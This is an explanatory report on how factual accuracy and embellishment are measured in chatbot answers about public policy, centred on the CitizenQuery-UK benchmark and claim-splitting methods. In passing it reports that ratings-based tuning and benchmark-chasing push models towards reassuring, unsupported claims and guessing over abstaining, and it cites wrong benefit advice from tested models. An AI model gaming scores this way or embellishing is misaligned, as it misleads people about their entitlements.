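# Factual Accuracy and Embellishment in AI Answers on Policy Topics

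## What accuracy and embellishment mean in a long answer

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about public policy, including who qualifies for a benefit, how to register to vote and what a party would do about rents. A single free-text reply may make ten or thirty separate statements. Many are true, some are false, and others go beyond the official rules without being exactly false. Factual accuracy is how well these statements agree with the facts. Embellishment is anything an answer adds beyond what its source supports, whether an invented detail, an unsupported description or a conclusion broader than the evidence justifies. Researchers have measured accuracy in many ways, but they have no standard measure of embellishment and mostly study it under other names.

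Accuracy is usually measured claim by claim, where a claim is one checkable statement. A sentence may contain several claims. For example, "Tenants over 65 can apply online until June" includes claims about who can apply, how, and until when. The grader may be a person, or a program that also splits the answer into claims. The grader compares each claim with a reference text or answer key and counts the claim as supported if the reference states or implies it.

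### How a model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (Dewri, 2025) describes how the model generates an answer. It splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layers of calculation weigh the tokens against one another and produce a probability for every token that could come next. The program drops the unlikely ones (it might keep the top ten), picks one of the rest at random according to their probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks whether the sentence is true, so the model may complete "The deadline is" with a date that is plausible but wrong.

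Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that this step favours replies that sound reassuring, whether or not they are true. Tests can have a similar effect. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) says that when benchmarks scored only how coherent or helpful a text seemed, teams trained their models towards higher scores, which had the side effect of producing references, links and factual claims with no basis.

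Scoring only right answers also has a defect, because a guess sometimes earns a point and an abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know") never does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on right answers, 24% to 22%, but it got 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for the newer model. The newer model abstained on 52% of the questions, and o4-mini on 1%.

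Many chatbots now also use retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents or web pages and gives their text to the model with the question. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from answering from training alone. Without retrieval, a model's information may be old or missing, while a model that uses retrieval may misread the text it receives. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks for the wife of Gerard I, Count of Guelders, the search returns a page about Gerard III, and the model names Gerard III's wife.

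Even when a model is given a relevant document, its answer can include things the document doesn't say, because its training still shapes every token. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) reports that models given the right context still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the context. Newer models work through a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training them to recognise their own mistakes as they reason. It still reports factual errors, though slightly fewer for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5.

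### Accuracy, faithfulness and three kinds of addition

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the source it is supposed to report, even if that source is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers from a council leaflet printed in 2024, and the benefit rate has gone up since then. Repeating the leaflet's rate would be faithful but inaccurate, while giving the current rate would be accurate but unfaithful to the leaflet.

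"Hallucination", the most common word for these faults, blurs the distinction. Wang and colleagues use a grid to separate whether an answer is factual from whether it is hallucinated, with slightly odd results. If a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris, which is known for the Eiffel Tower", they class the answer as "hallucinated but factual" because the question did not mention the tower. If a model is asked who landed on the moon with Apollo 11 and names only Neil Armstrong, they class the answer as non-factual but not hallucinated, because it is incomplete. The Eiffel Tower remark is a harmless embellishment, and few people outside the field would call it a hallucination.

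Other additions are less harmless. An answer about a housing benefit might say that applications close in March when they close in January. It might also say that the scheme "has given many families peace of mind", which nobody could check with reasonable effort. Both additions are non-factual embellishments. If the answer correctly adds that the council set up the scheme in 2019, but the source leaves this out, that addition is merely unsupported.

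Studies differ on whether to count a true but unsupported addition as an error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) and *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) both examine text that models write from tables of data, and both separate statements that contradict the data from those that are "not checkable" against it. A true fact from elsewhere therefore gets the same label as a baseless claim, and the grader doesn't have to determine which it is.

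By contrast, *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025), a study of an assistant that explains companies' privacy policies, accepted general background knowledge where the policy lacked the information a user wanted, as long as that knowledge was correct and the policy did not contradict it. That rule suits a reader who just wants a correct answer, but it is rather unsuitable for a government office, which has to stand behind every sentence its chatbot publishes. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of machine-written summaries, allows for uncertain cases by using the labels "questionable" and "benign" alongside "unwanted".

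### Embellishment under other names

In research on generated text, "embellishment" first referred to something desirable. Berov and Standvoss (2018), in *Discourse Embellishment Using a Deep Encoder-Decoder Network*, defined "textual embellishment" as rewriting a text with more complex vocabulary and sentence structure while keeping its meaning. They wanted it for computer-generated stories. By their definition, a successful embellishment adds no claims, which is nearly the opposite of the fault at issue in policy answers.

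*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) comes closest to measuring embellishment. It pooled 6,461 texts from six datasets in which people had already marked the unsupported words, and tested how well various programs could find the same passages. A detector built on the model GPT-5-mini found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 marked passages. Another model, GPT-5.4, then sorted the 2,524 that the detector had missed. It attributed 64% to mistakes by the human markers, 14% to overgeneralisation, 11% to unsupported detail, 7% to misattribution and 3% to subjective language. Overgeneralisation, unsupported detail and subjective language all describe embellishment, though no category has that name, and together they account for about 700 passages. These figures cover only what one detector missed, so they don't show how often models embellish. Experts did not check GPT-5.4's sorting by hand.

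Other studies use different names for the same fault. Li and colleagues list "fabrication", which includes both unverifiable statements and overclaims. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), who tested chatbots on a reporting task about TikTok litigation and policy, call it hallucination and sort it by type and severity. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), in which models restated opinions that French citizens had sent to a public consultation, uses "over-analysis" for cases where the model added analysis or a conclusion that the citizen had not written. A good part of the human editing in that project apparently went into removing these additions.

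Some labels concern the strength of a claim more than its content. Dewri's "overstatement" covers answers that turn "might" into "will" or drop an exception, so that a right looks firmer than it is. An "overgeneralisation" is a conclusion broader than the text it summarises. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found overgeneralisation in most of the models they tested on scientific papers, according to the press release *Prominent chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings, study shows* (2025).

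Journalists who grade chatbot answers about the news call it editorialising when a chatbot adds its own opinion. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, also treats verbosity as a fault, because even an accurate answer can overwhelm people with information they did not need.

Rates from these different schemes are not directly comparable. Among the summaries in Huang and Lane's collection, markers flagged 3% of the words in one dataset and 46.6% in another. Older and weaker models wrote many of the texts in the second dataset, which must explain part of the gap, but Huang and Lane think differences in the markers' instructions also contributed.

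### One answer, three scores

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the rule. A city pays a winter heating grant and lists the conditions on one web page. A resident asks a chatbot about the grant and gets an answer with ten claims.

| Claim in the answer | Does the city's page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The grant is $300 | Yes | Yes |
| The city pays it once each winter | Yes | Yes |
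| Applicants must live in the city | Yes | Yes |
| Household income must be below $40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Applications open on October 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Applicants need proof of address | Yes | Yes |
| Residents can apply online | Yes | Yes |
| The council created the grant in 2019 | No | Yes |
| A local charity also helps with heating bills | No | Yes |
| Applications close on March 31 | No (the page gives January 31) | No |

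The answer scores 70% if a grader checks whether the page supports each claim, and 90% if the grader checks whether each claim is true. Its claim-level error rate, the share of claims that are wrong or unsupported, is therefore 30% on the support test, or 10% if only false claims count. The answer-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one error, so this answer counts as wrong under either test.

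All three scores are valid. The support score takes the least work to produce, because the grader needs only the city's page, and it suits a city that wants its chatbot to relay only the city's own rules. The truth score takes more work because someone has to find out when the council created the grant. A resident who applies in February will probably agree with the strictest grader.

Padding also changes the percentage of true claims. If the chatbot adds ten more correct remarks about the history of heating grants, the truth score rises from 90% to 95%, while the support score drops from 70% to 35%. If it instead leaves out the two harmless extras in the original answer, the truth score falls to 87.5%. The wrong deadline appears in all three versions. Counting claims gives the deadline the same weight as the founding year, so some studies also grade errors by severity.

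### Why length matters

Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false, and that each claim is false or true independently of the others. The chance that a claim is true is 0.98, the chance that all *n* claims in an answer are true is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one false claim is what remains:

P(at least one false claim) = 1 − 0.98^*n*

If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer of ten claims has about an 18% chance of containing an error. The chance is about 45% for thirty claims (1 − 0.98^30) and 70% for sixty. To limit errors to one in twenty thirty-claim answers, a developer would have to reduce the rate of false claims to about 0.17%, or one in nearly 600.

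This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Errors may cluster, since an answer that starts from the wrong year's rules can get the amount, the income limit and the deadline wrong together. The same 2% claim-level error rate is compatible with anything from 2% to 60% of answers containing an error. The figure is 2% if all the errors are in answers that are wrong from end to end, and 60% (30 × 2%) if no answer contains more than one error.

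The error rate may also change as an answer gets longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that precision, the share of claims that are correct, falls in longer answers, and tested three possible reasons. An early error may lead to later ones, the growing text may become harder to keep consistent, or the model may use its more reliable material first and then fill the remaining space with less reliable details, which the paper calls "facts exhaustion". If the first ten claims each carry a 2% risk of error and the next twenty each carry 4%, the thirty-claim answer has a 64% chance of containing an error, compared with 45% if every claim carried a 2% risk.

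Published figures show that the two rates are only loosely linked. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, gives both. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of answers contained a major incorrect claim, with an average of 7.7 correct claims per answer. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5%, 4.8% and 7.2. Given the claim-level rates and average lengths, the formula predicts errors in about 70% of o3's answers and 29% of gpt-5-thinking's. The published answer-level rates are far lower, no doubt partly because they count only *major* errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster. The chart does not include enough data to separate the two effects.

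In a later test, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers had a major error, according to Aigazine, an AI news site reporting on the system card for GPT-5.2. The claim-level rate had fallen to a quarter of the earlier figure, while the answer-level rate had risen by half. Longer answers or a broader definition of a major error could explain this. The definition changed again in the GPT-5.6 card, where the answer-level rate counts any error, in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes.

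Length can inflate scores as well as error rates. When graders use a checklist of good points, a longer answer has more chances to include them. On one medical test, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered the score of GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,863 characters, from 48.0 to 39.6. A checklist for answers about benefit rules would reward padding in the same way.

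### What an answer leaves out

All the scores above measure what is in the answer. Omission is a separate fault, which a grader checking claim by claim will miss. A chatbot that replied only "The grant is $300" would score 100% on support and on truth, but a family earning $50,000 could apply without learning that they were ineligible.

To measure omission, a grader needs a list of everything the answer should have contained. Such lists are rare, but *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* uses a benchmark of 7,253 cases for which all the relevant facts are known. The most precise of the leading models covered fewer than half of those facts and came last when the models were ranked by F1, an average of precision and coverage that stays low if either one is low. In the heating-grant case, if the city's page contains fourteen facts that an applicant needs and the answer states seven, coverage is 50%.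 Combined with the 70% precision on the support test, that gives an F1 of 58%.

Dewri gives an example closer to policy. He supplied GPT-4o with the privacy policy of the IEEE, an engineers' association, and asked whether the IEEE would comply with a request to erase his data under the GDPR, the European data protection law. The answer opened with "Yes" and explained where to send the request, but did not mention that the law allows exceptions, for instance where an organisation needs the data for legal claims. When Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer", the answer included a paragraph on the exceptions. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, however, answers remained incomplete even after explicit requests for thoroughness. Such a request can evidently recover a particular missing point without making the answer complete, and it only helps people who suspect that something is missing.

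Many error schemes exclude omissions. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* does not mark them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* catches some of them indirectly through its "misleading" category, which covers statements that are technically true but leave out something important.

### Facts, forecasts and value judgements

Measuring accuracy claim by claim assumes that each claim is true or false and that someone can find out which. Wang and colleagues limit their survey to undisputed facts with a clear meaning, but answers about policy seldom contain only such facts. For example, an answer about a bill to raise the minimum wage might include three kinds of claim. "The bill sets the minimum at $17 from January" is a fact that can be checked against the text of the bill. "The rise will cost 20,000 jobs" is a forecast that no source can confirm or refute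 today, and even in three years economists would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without the rise. "The rise is long overdue" is a value judgement, and people who agreed on every fact and forecast could still disagree about it.

Graders can check whether a forecast or judgement is reported correctly if the answer says whose it is. "The budget office expects the rise to eliminate 20,000 jobs" is a factual claim about the budget office, which graders can check against the office's report. If the answer says only that the rise will eliminate 20,000 jobs, they can't check the claim. Attribution loss means turning a named person's or body's opinion into a plain statement of fact. It is hard to measure because graders who set aside uncheckable claims will also set aside the sentences where it has happened.

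Faithfulness can be assessed for opinions as well as factual claims. The citizens' submissions in *The GDN-CC Dataset* are opinions, and it was possible to see that a model had added its own conclusion without deciding whether the submissions were correct. A single sentence can also combine fact and judgement. "Unemployment fell last year" may be true on one official measure and false on another, and "the scheme is generous" is a judgement phrased as a description.

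Li and colleagues go further and argue that oversimplified or slanted text can pass conventional accuracy checks. Their argument is conceptual and they don't report how often this happens, but an example is easy to construct. An answer that listed four true costs of a policy from an official assessment, but none of the benefits listed beside them, would score 100% on both support and truth.

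## Answers about UK government rules, checked against gov.uk

Answers about government rules are generally easier to check than forecasts or value judgements, because there is usually an official text to check them against. In the UK, most of that text is on gov.uk. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used the site to build CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers about benefits, tax, immigration, driving and other public services. They tested eleven AI models on part of it.

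The government now runs its own chatbot for such questions, GOV.UK Chat. More than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions between its soft launch in March 2026 and mid-May, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the chatbot uses retrieval. The models in the benchmark had to answer from their training alone, so their scores don't measure how well GOV.UK Chat works. Their answers are closer to what people get from a general chatbot that doesn't search the web.

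### The questions and the answer key

Majithia and colleagues gave the text of 2,781 gov.uk pages, one page at a time, to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct. For each page, the model invented people of various ages, incomes and levels of education in different parts of the UK, then wrote a question each might ask and an answer based only on the page. The team aimed for nine question-answer pairs per page and removed faulty output. To make the questions sound natural, the team drew on the style of real requests for advice on Reddit and other forums. One question is how to book a driving theory test and what information the applicant must provide. The average answer has 499 characters, or roughly 80 words.

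The team compared chatbots' answers with these model-written answers, each of which gives the rules that apply to one particular person. They didn't use the full gov.uk pages because a single page often contains rules for many kinds of reader ("if you are under 18", "if you are not a British citizen"), and the grader would have to work out which ones apply. They also decided against checking claims by web search, since gov.uk is the only authority on these rules and other sites may be out of date.

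The reference is only 80 words long, so a true claim that appears on gov.uk still counts as unsupported if the reference leaves it out.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The grading method comes from *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and divided each biography into claims they called "atomic facts". Freelancers checked each fact against Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which used web search. Grading whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

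Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which language models split and check the text. Its estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit these assumptions fairly well. Benefit rules are a poor fit for the assumption that all facts matter equally, as the wrong deadline for the heating grant showed. FActScore also ignores omissions.

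SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. Wei and colleagues added a score called F1@K to penalise short answers, where K is the number of facts a complete answer should contain.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE extracted claims that nobody could check, such as "I am 1000% better". It also turned one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims and keeps times, places and other conditions attached to them. Three people compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

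VeriScore sets K at the median number of facts that models produce for each type of task. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls this a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. In CitizenQuery-UK, K is the number of facts in the expected answer to each question. This choice is less arbitrary, but it still depends on how much the Qwen model wrote.

### From an answer to a score

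To grade replies, Majithia and colleagues first use a small classifier to sort them into six types. They treat four of these as abstentions: refusals, admissions of not knowing, replies that only dispute the question's premise, and replies that set out two opposing views. A reply with a disclaimer still counts as an answer, as does any reply that the classifier is less than 92.5% confident about. Abstentions get no accuracy score, so they don't affect a model's average.

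Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, then splits each remaining answer into claims, using SAFE's instructions and a few worked examples similar to the text it is splitting. The team had already split the expected answers in the same way, so every tested model's answers are compared with the same list of reference facts.

Finally, the same Llama model compares each claim with the whole list of reference facts and marks it as supported or unsupported. It has no separate label for contradictions, so a wrong deadline and a correct tip that is missing from the reference are both marked unsupported.

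Let *K* be the number of facts in the reference, *N* the number of claims in the answer and *S* the number of claims marked as supported. The scores are then:

precision = *S* / *N*

recall@K = *S* / *K*, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

verbosity = *N* − *K*

Suppose the reference has ten facts and the answer makes twenty claims, twelve of them supported. Precision is 60%, and recall is 100% because twelve exceeds ten. F1@K is 0.75. Verbosity, which Majithia and colleagues write as ΔK, is +10 because the answer makes ten more claims than the reference has facts. It is one of the few direct measures of over-answering, though it shows only how much a model added, not whether the additions were true.

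### What the eleven models scored

The main test used 7,355 of the questions, or a sample of 500 for the four models listed as ChatGPT. It was "zero-shot", meaning the prompts included no sample answers.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Abstentions | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
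| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
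| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Every model wrote more claims than the reference contained, and the models rarely abstained. The true abstention rates may be lower than the table shows, because in hand checks the classifier mistook about 0.67% of valid answers for abstentions. Only Kimi K2's abstention rate is clearly above that error rate. Majithia and colleagues don't report how often the classifier missed a real abstention.

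Small differences between the ChatGPT models mean little. With 500 questions and a standard deviation of 0.33, each model's mean has a standard error of about 0.015, and ChatGPT 5.2 is only 0.024 ahead of the much older 4o. These figures are weak evidence for the steady improvement that Majithia and colleagues see across the ChatGPT models.

The spread within each model is more worrying than the averages. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.95, yet its mean was 0.81. A model that scored 0.94 on 86% of the questions and zero on the other 14% would have almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation. The real scores are no doubt more varied, but many answers must have scored close to zero. The same calculation gives about 14% zeros for each of the other three ChatGPT models and about 4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

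An answer scores zero only if the judge accepts none of its claims, which is strange for an answer of twenty-odd claims from a model that usually does well. Majithia and colleagues blame unpredictable failures by the models, and some answers may have been entirely wrong. Others may have been empty or cut short, or the scoring program may have failed to read the judge's verdicts. The published averages don't show which of these causes was responsible.

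The Open Data Institute, where Majithia works, published some of the errors. Guardian's Allowance is a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. GPT-OSS-20B's answer wrongly limited it to guardians of a child who has died and excluded anyone who receives other benefits for the child. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate. Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline.

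Mistakes like these barely lower F1@K. For example, an answer about Guardian's Allowance might make 22 claims, of which the judge accepts 20 and two are false. If the reference has ten facts, precision is 91%, recall is 100% and F1@K is 0.95. That is higher than GPT-OSS-20B's median score, even though the advice could stop an eligible family from applying.

### When models said less

In a second test, each model first saw three sample questions with answers of about four sentences each, a technique called few-shot prompting. Six models then wrote fewer claims than before, and mean F1@K fell for five of them: Llama 3.1 8B by 0.045, GPT-OSS-20B by 0.043, Gemini 3 Flash by 0.012, Claude 4.5 Haiku by 0.010 and Llama 3.3 70B by 0.006. The sixth, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote 1.7 fewer claims and gained 0.010.

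The other five models wrote more. Four of them scored higher, and o3 scored lower. (The paper's discussion names ChatGPT 5.2 as the model that wrote more and got less right, but according to its tables that was o3.)

The Open Data Institute overstated the result in its summary, which said that factual accuracy dropped when researchers forced models to be more concise. The models that wrote less cut only 0.6 to 3.4 claims per answer, and most of the losses were tiny. F1@K also measures coverage, not just accuracy. If a model goes from sixteen supported claims out of twenty to eight out of ten, its precision stays at 80%, but its F1@K against a reference of ten facts falls from 0.89 to 0.80. Majithia and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so the shorter answers may have contained a larger share of errors or just left more out.

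### Ten facts and twenty supported claims

Claude 4.5 Haiku's scores have an odd implication. Suppose a reference contains ten facts. With 16.6 extra claims, the answer has 26.6. If the judge accepted ten or fewer of them, F1@K could not exceed 0.55, so a score of 0.87 requires more than ten supported claims and therefore full recall. With recall at 1, the F1 formula gives:

precision = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.87 / 1.13 ≈ 0.77

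The judge must have found that a text with only ten facts supported about 20 claims (77% of 26.6). For ChatGPT 5.2, the same calculation gives about 16 supported claims out of 24.

Claude's answer has more supported claims than the reference has facts under any realistic assumption about the reference's length. If the reference had 20 facts, Claude's answer would have about 28 supported claims. The two counts would be equal only if the reference had about 55 facts, far more than anyone could fit into 80 words.

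Averages can be combined only roughly, because the mean of many F1 scores is not the F1 score of a mean answer. A minority of very long answers could also account for many of the extra claims. But the test limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and half of Claude's answers scored above 0.92, which requires a precision of at least 85%. Averaging therefore probably doesn't explain all the extra claims.

Repetition could explain some of it. The formula counts every supported claim, even if several state the same fact. An answer that stated one correct fact ten times would get a perfect F1@K against a ten-fact reference. Majithia and colleagues adopted F1@K partly to prevent this, but the formula penalises only claims that the judge rejects. They also describe the longest answers, including Claude's, as containing tables and "repeated or loosely related information". However, their human checkers rarely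 found overlapping claims in the splitter's lists.

If the checkers were right about that, a lenient judge is the more likely explanation. A small model may mark a claim as supported because it is true, or sounds true, even though the reference doesn't contain it. Automatic checkers tend to be lenient. In one comparison in *Verify with Caution* (2025), GPT-3's error rate was 76.2% according to human labels but 63.0% with GPT-4-turbo as the checker. Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from the various stages of grading and found "only minor variance" between the judge and people, but they give no figure for agreement. Part of the surplus could also be legitimate, since one fact can support several claims. For example, "Applicants must be over 65" supports both "a 40-year-old cannot apply" and "there is an age limit".

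The verbosity figure may be inflated, because the human checkers found that the splitter generally produced two or three more claims than a person would. Majithia and colleagues expect this to cancel out, since the same splitter handled both the answer and the reference. It does if the splitter adds the same number of claims to each, but not if it adds more to longer texts. For example, if it turned every two claims into three, a reference of eight claims and an answer of eighteen would become twelve and twenty-seven, and the gap would grow from ten to fifteen.

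The 16.6 extra claims in the ten-fact illustration cannot all be counted as embellishments. The judge rejects only about six of the 26.6 claims. The other extra claims are repetitions, finely split statements and additions that the judge accepted, in unknown proportions.

### A contestant as judge, and a model-written key

The Llama model that split and judged the answers was also one of the eleven models tested. Majithia and colleagues chose it for its speed and accessibility, citing *OpenFActScore* (2025) on how well models of similar size perform, and they warn that it may have favoured its own answers. It came third in the main test, ahead of much larger models, and the larger Llama model came second. In the few-shot test, however, it fell to eighth with the same judge, so any favouritism was not enough to keep it near the top. The judge also assesses short, separate claims, which carry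 little of a model's style. It may also make mistakes as a judge, since it is the model that invented the court order for birth certificates. *OpenGovCorpus*, an earlier version of the benchmark by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, used human graders and several kinds of model.

The answer key may be the less reliable part of the test. A model wrote the expected answers, and the scoring treats each one as a perfect representation of the gov.uk text. Three people reviewed the same 100 pairs twice, and the team adjusted its instructions afterwards, but the paper gives no error rate for the key.

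One question-answer pair printed in the paper is garbled. An employer asks for help paying a tax refund to an employee. According to the expected answer, approved refunds typically take three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details. Ten days is less than three weeks, so the "but" makes no sense. The invented employer is also under 18. A chatbot that explained the timing clearly might lose points for disagreeing with the expected answer.

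The answer key also goes out of date when details such as benefit rates change, and Majithia and colleagues are working on regular updates. They instructed the Qwen model to ask only about definite information and to avoid words such as "may" and "might". This makes grading easier, but it leaves out cases where officials have discretion, which are where a confident chatbot could do the most damage.

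### How the split changes the score

The method depends on the list of claims, which varies greatly with how the text is split. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B two sets of instructions for splitting the same texts. The model extracted an average of 22.9 claims with FActScore's instructions and 8.3 with VeriScore's. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete systems on 380 answers of about 465 words each. SAFE checked 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34 and a newer system called FastFact 17.

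Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can raise its accuracy score. If only the deadline is wrong in "Residents over 65 who live alone can claim $300 until March 31", the sentence scores 0% as a single claim but 80% as five claims (residents can claim, the age limit, living alone, the amount and the deadline). The same effect appears in the dataset behind *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), where 20.3% of the original claims are false, but only 8.3% of the smaller claims made from them are.

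Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove context they need. A sentence about a film director may yield the claim "He was a director", and the checker can't tell who "he" is. But if adding the context back turns the claim into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", it is unclear whether the checker should verify his profession, his influence or the decade.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) measured how much this matters in *DnDScore*, using biographies from twelve language models. They kept the texts fixed, so the biographies' accuracy did not change, and varied only how claims were split, given context and checked. Under FActScore, the average score was 33.0% for bare claims and as high as 47.7% with context added. When the checker was given each claim with its context and told which part to verify, one combination reached 61.5%.

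Wanner and colleagues also filtered out repeated and uninformative claims. This cut the average list from 43.5 claims to 24.0 but lowered the basic FActScore only from 33.0% to 32.3%, so repetition doesn't necessarily distort a simple percentage much. It is a bigger problem for CitizenQuery-UK, where both recall and verbosity depend on the number of claims.

Government rules are especially vulnerable to lost context because they consist largely of conditions. If a splitter reduced the false statement about the maternity grant in Scotland to "The Sure Start Maternity Grant is available", the error would disappear and the judge would probably accept the claim. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a related fault, in which the splitter corrects a wrong birth date and the answer gets credit for a fact it didn't contain.

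Even an intact claim may be irrelevant to the question. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of training models to be more accurate and found that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all give credit for supported but irrelevant claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. The choices of K, judge and evidence source each changed the results more than any of the training methods did. CitizenQuery-UK should suffer less from irrelevant claims because an 80-word reference can support few of them, but this depends on the judge's accuracy.

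Some evidence suggests that carefully splitting answers into separate claims does little harm. *VetScore* (2026), which grades long answers about veterinary medicine, checked 120 split passages by hand. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, with only a small effect on the combined score. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that scoring separate claims generally worked better than scoring sentences for finding likely errors. But *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting took two to four times as much computation with no consistent gain in accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck* may help reconcile these findings. It found that splitting improved verdicts when each small claim had its own matching evidence, but could be useless or harmful when the evidence was coarse.

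### Proposed remedies

One approach is to fit the splitter to the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed rule works poorly when texts vary in how many facts they put in a sentence, and adjusts the splitting to each text. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, this method hardly split the texts, producing 1.7 claims on average. Their own method trains the splitter with rewards for clear, complete claims and for correct verdicts by the checker. It produced about eight claims per text and scored 71.8 on a scale where 100 means that every verdict matches the human labels. This was a modest gain over VeriScore's splitting instructions, which scored 69.8. FActScore's scored 65.5.

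*ElementCheck*, by Wang, Du and colleagues, instead keeps most sentences whole. It maps how the people, places and things in a sentence are connected, and checks the parts separately only if those connections are complicated. On sentences that both systems covered, it was about as good as VeriScore at telling supported from unsupported statements (73.8% against 74.4%), with roughly half as many items to check per answer. Keeping sentences whole should suit conditional rules, because the condition stays next to the entitlement.

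Other proposals check the splitter's output. Huang tests whether the claims together cover the original text, whether the text supports each one, and whether they overlap. *CREDENCE* (2026) proposes checks and repairs that can follow any splitter. Either could be added to CitizenQuery-UK without replacing its questions, and Huang's overlap test would show how much of Claude's surplus is repetition.

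*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is meant to keep both the small units and their context. It divides a complex claim into a core fact and a set of qualifiers, such as a date or an exception, and scores each part. If an answer gives France's population correctly and rightly excludes overseas departments but gets the year wrong, it earns two points out of three, where VeriScore would give zero. Repeated parts count only once. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. Partial credit is sensible for a population figure, but in benefit rules the qualifier often decides whether someone gets the money. The false condition in the Guardian's Allowance answer would count as one faulty qualifier, and the rest of the claim would still earn points.

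## Voting information before the 2026 US midterm elections

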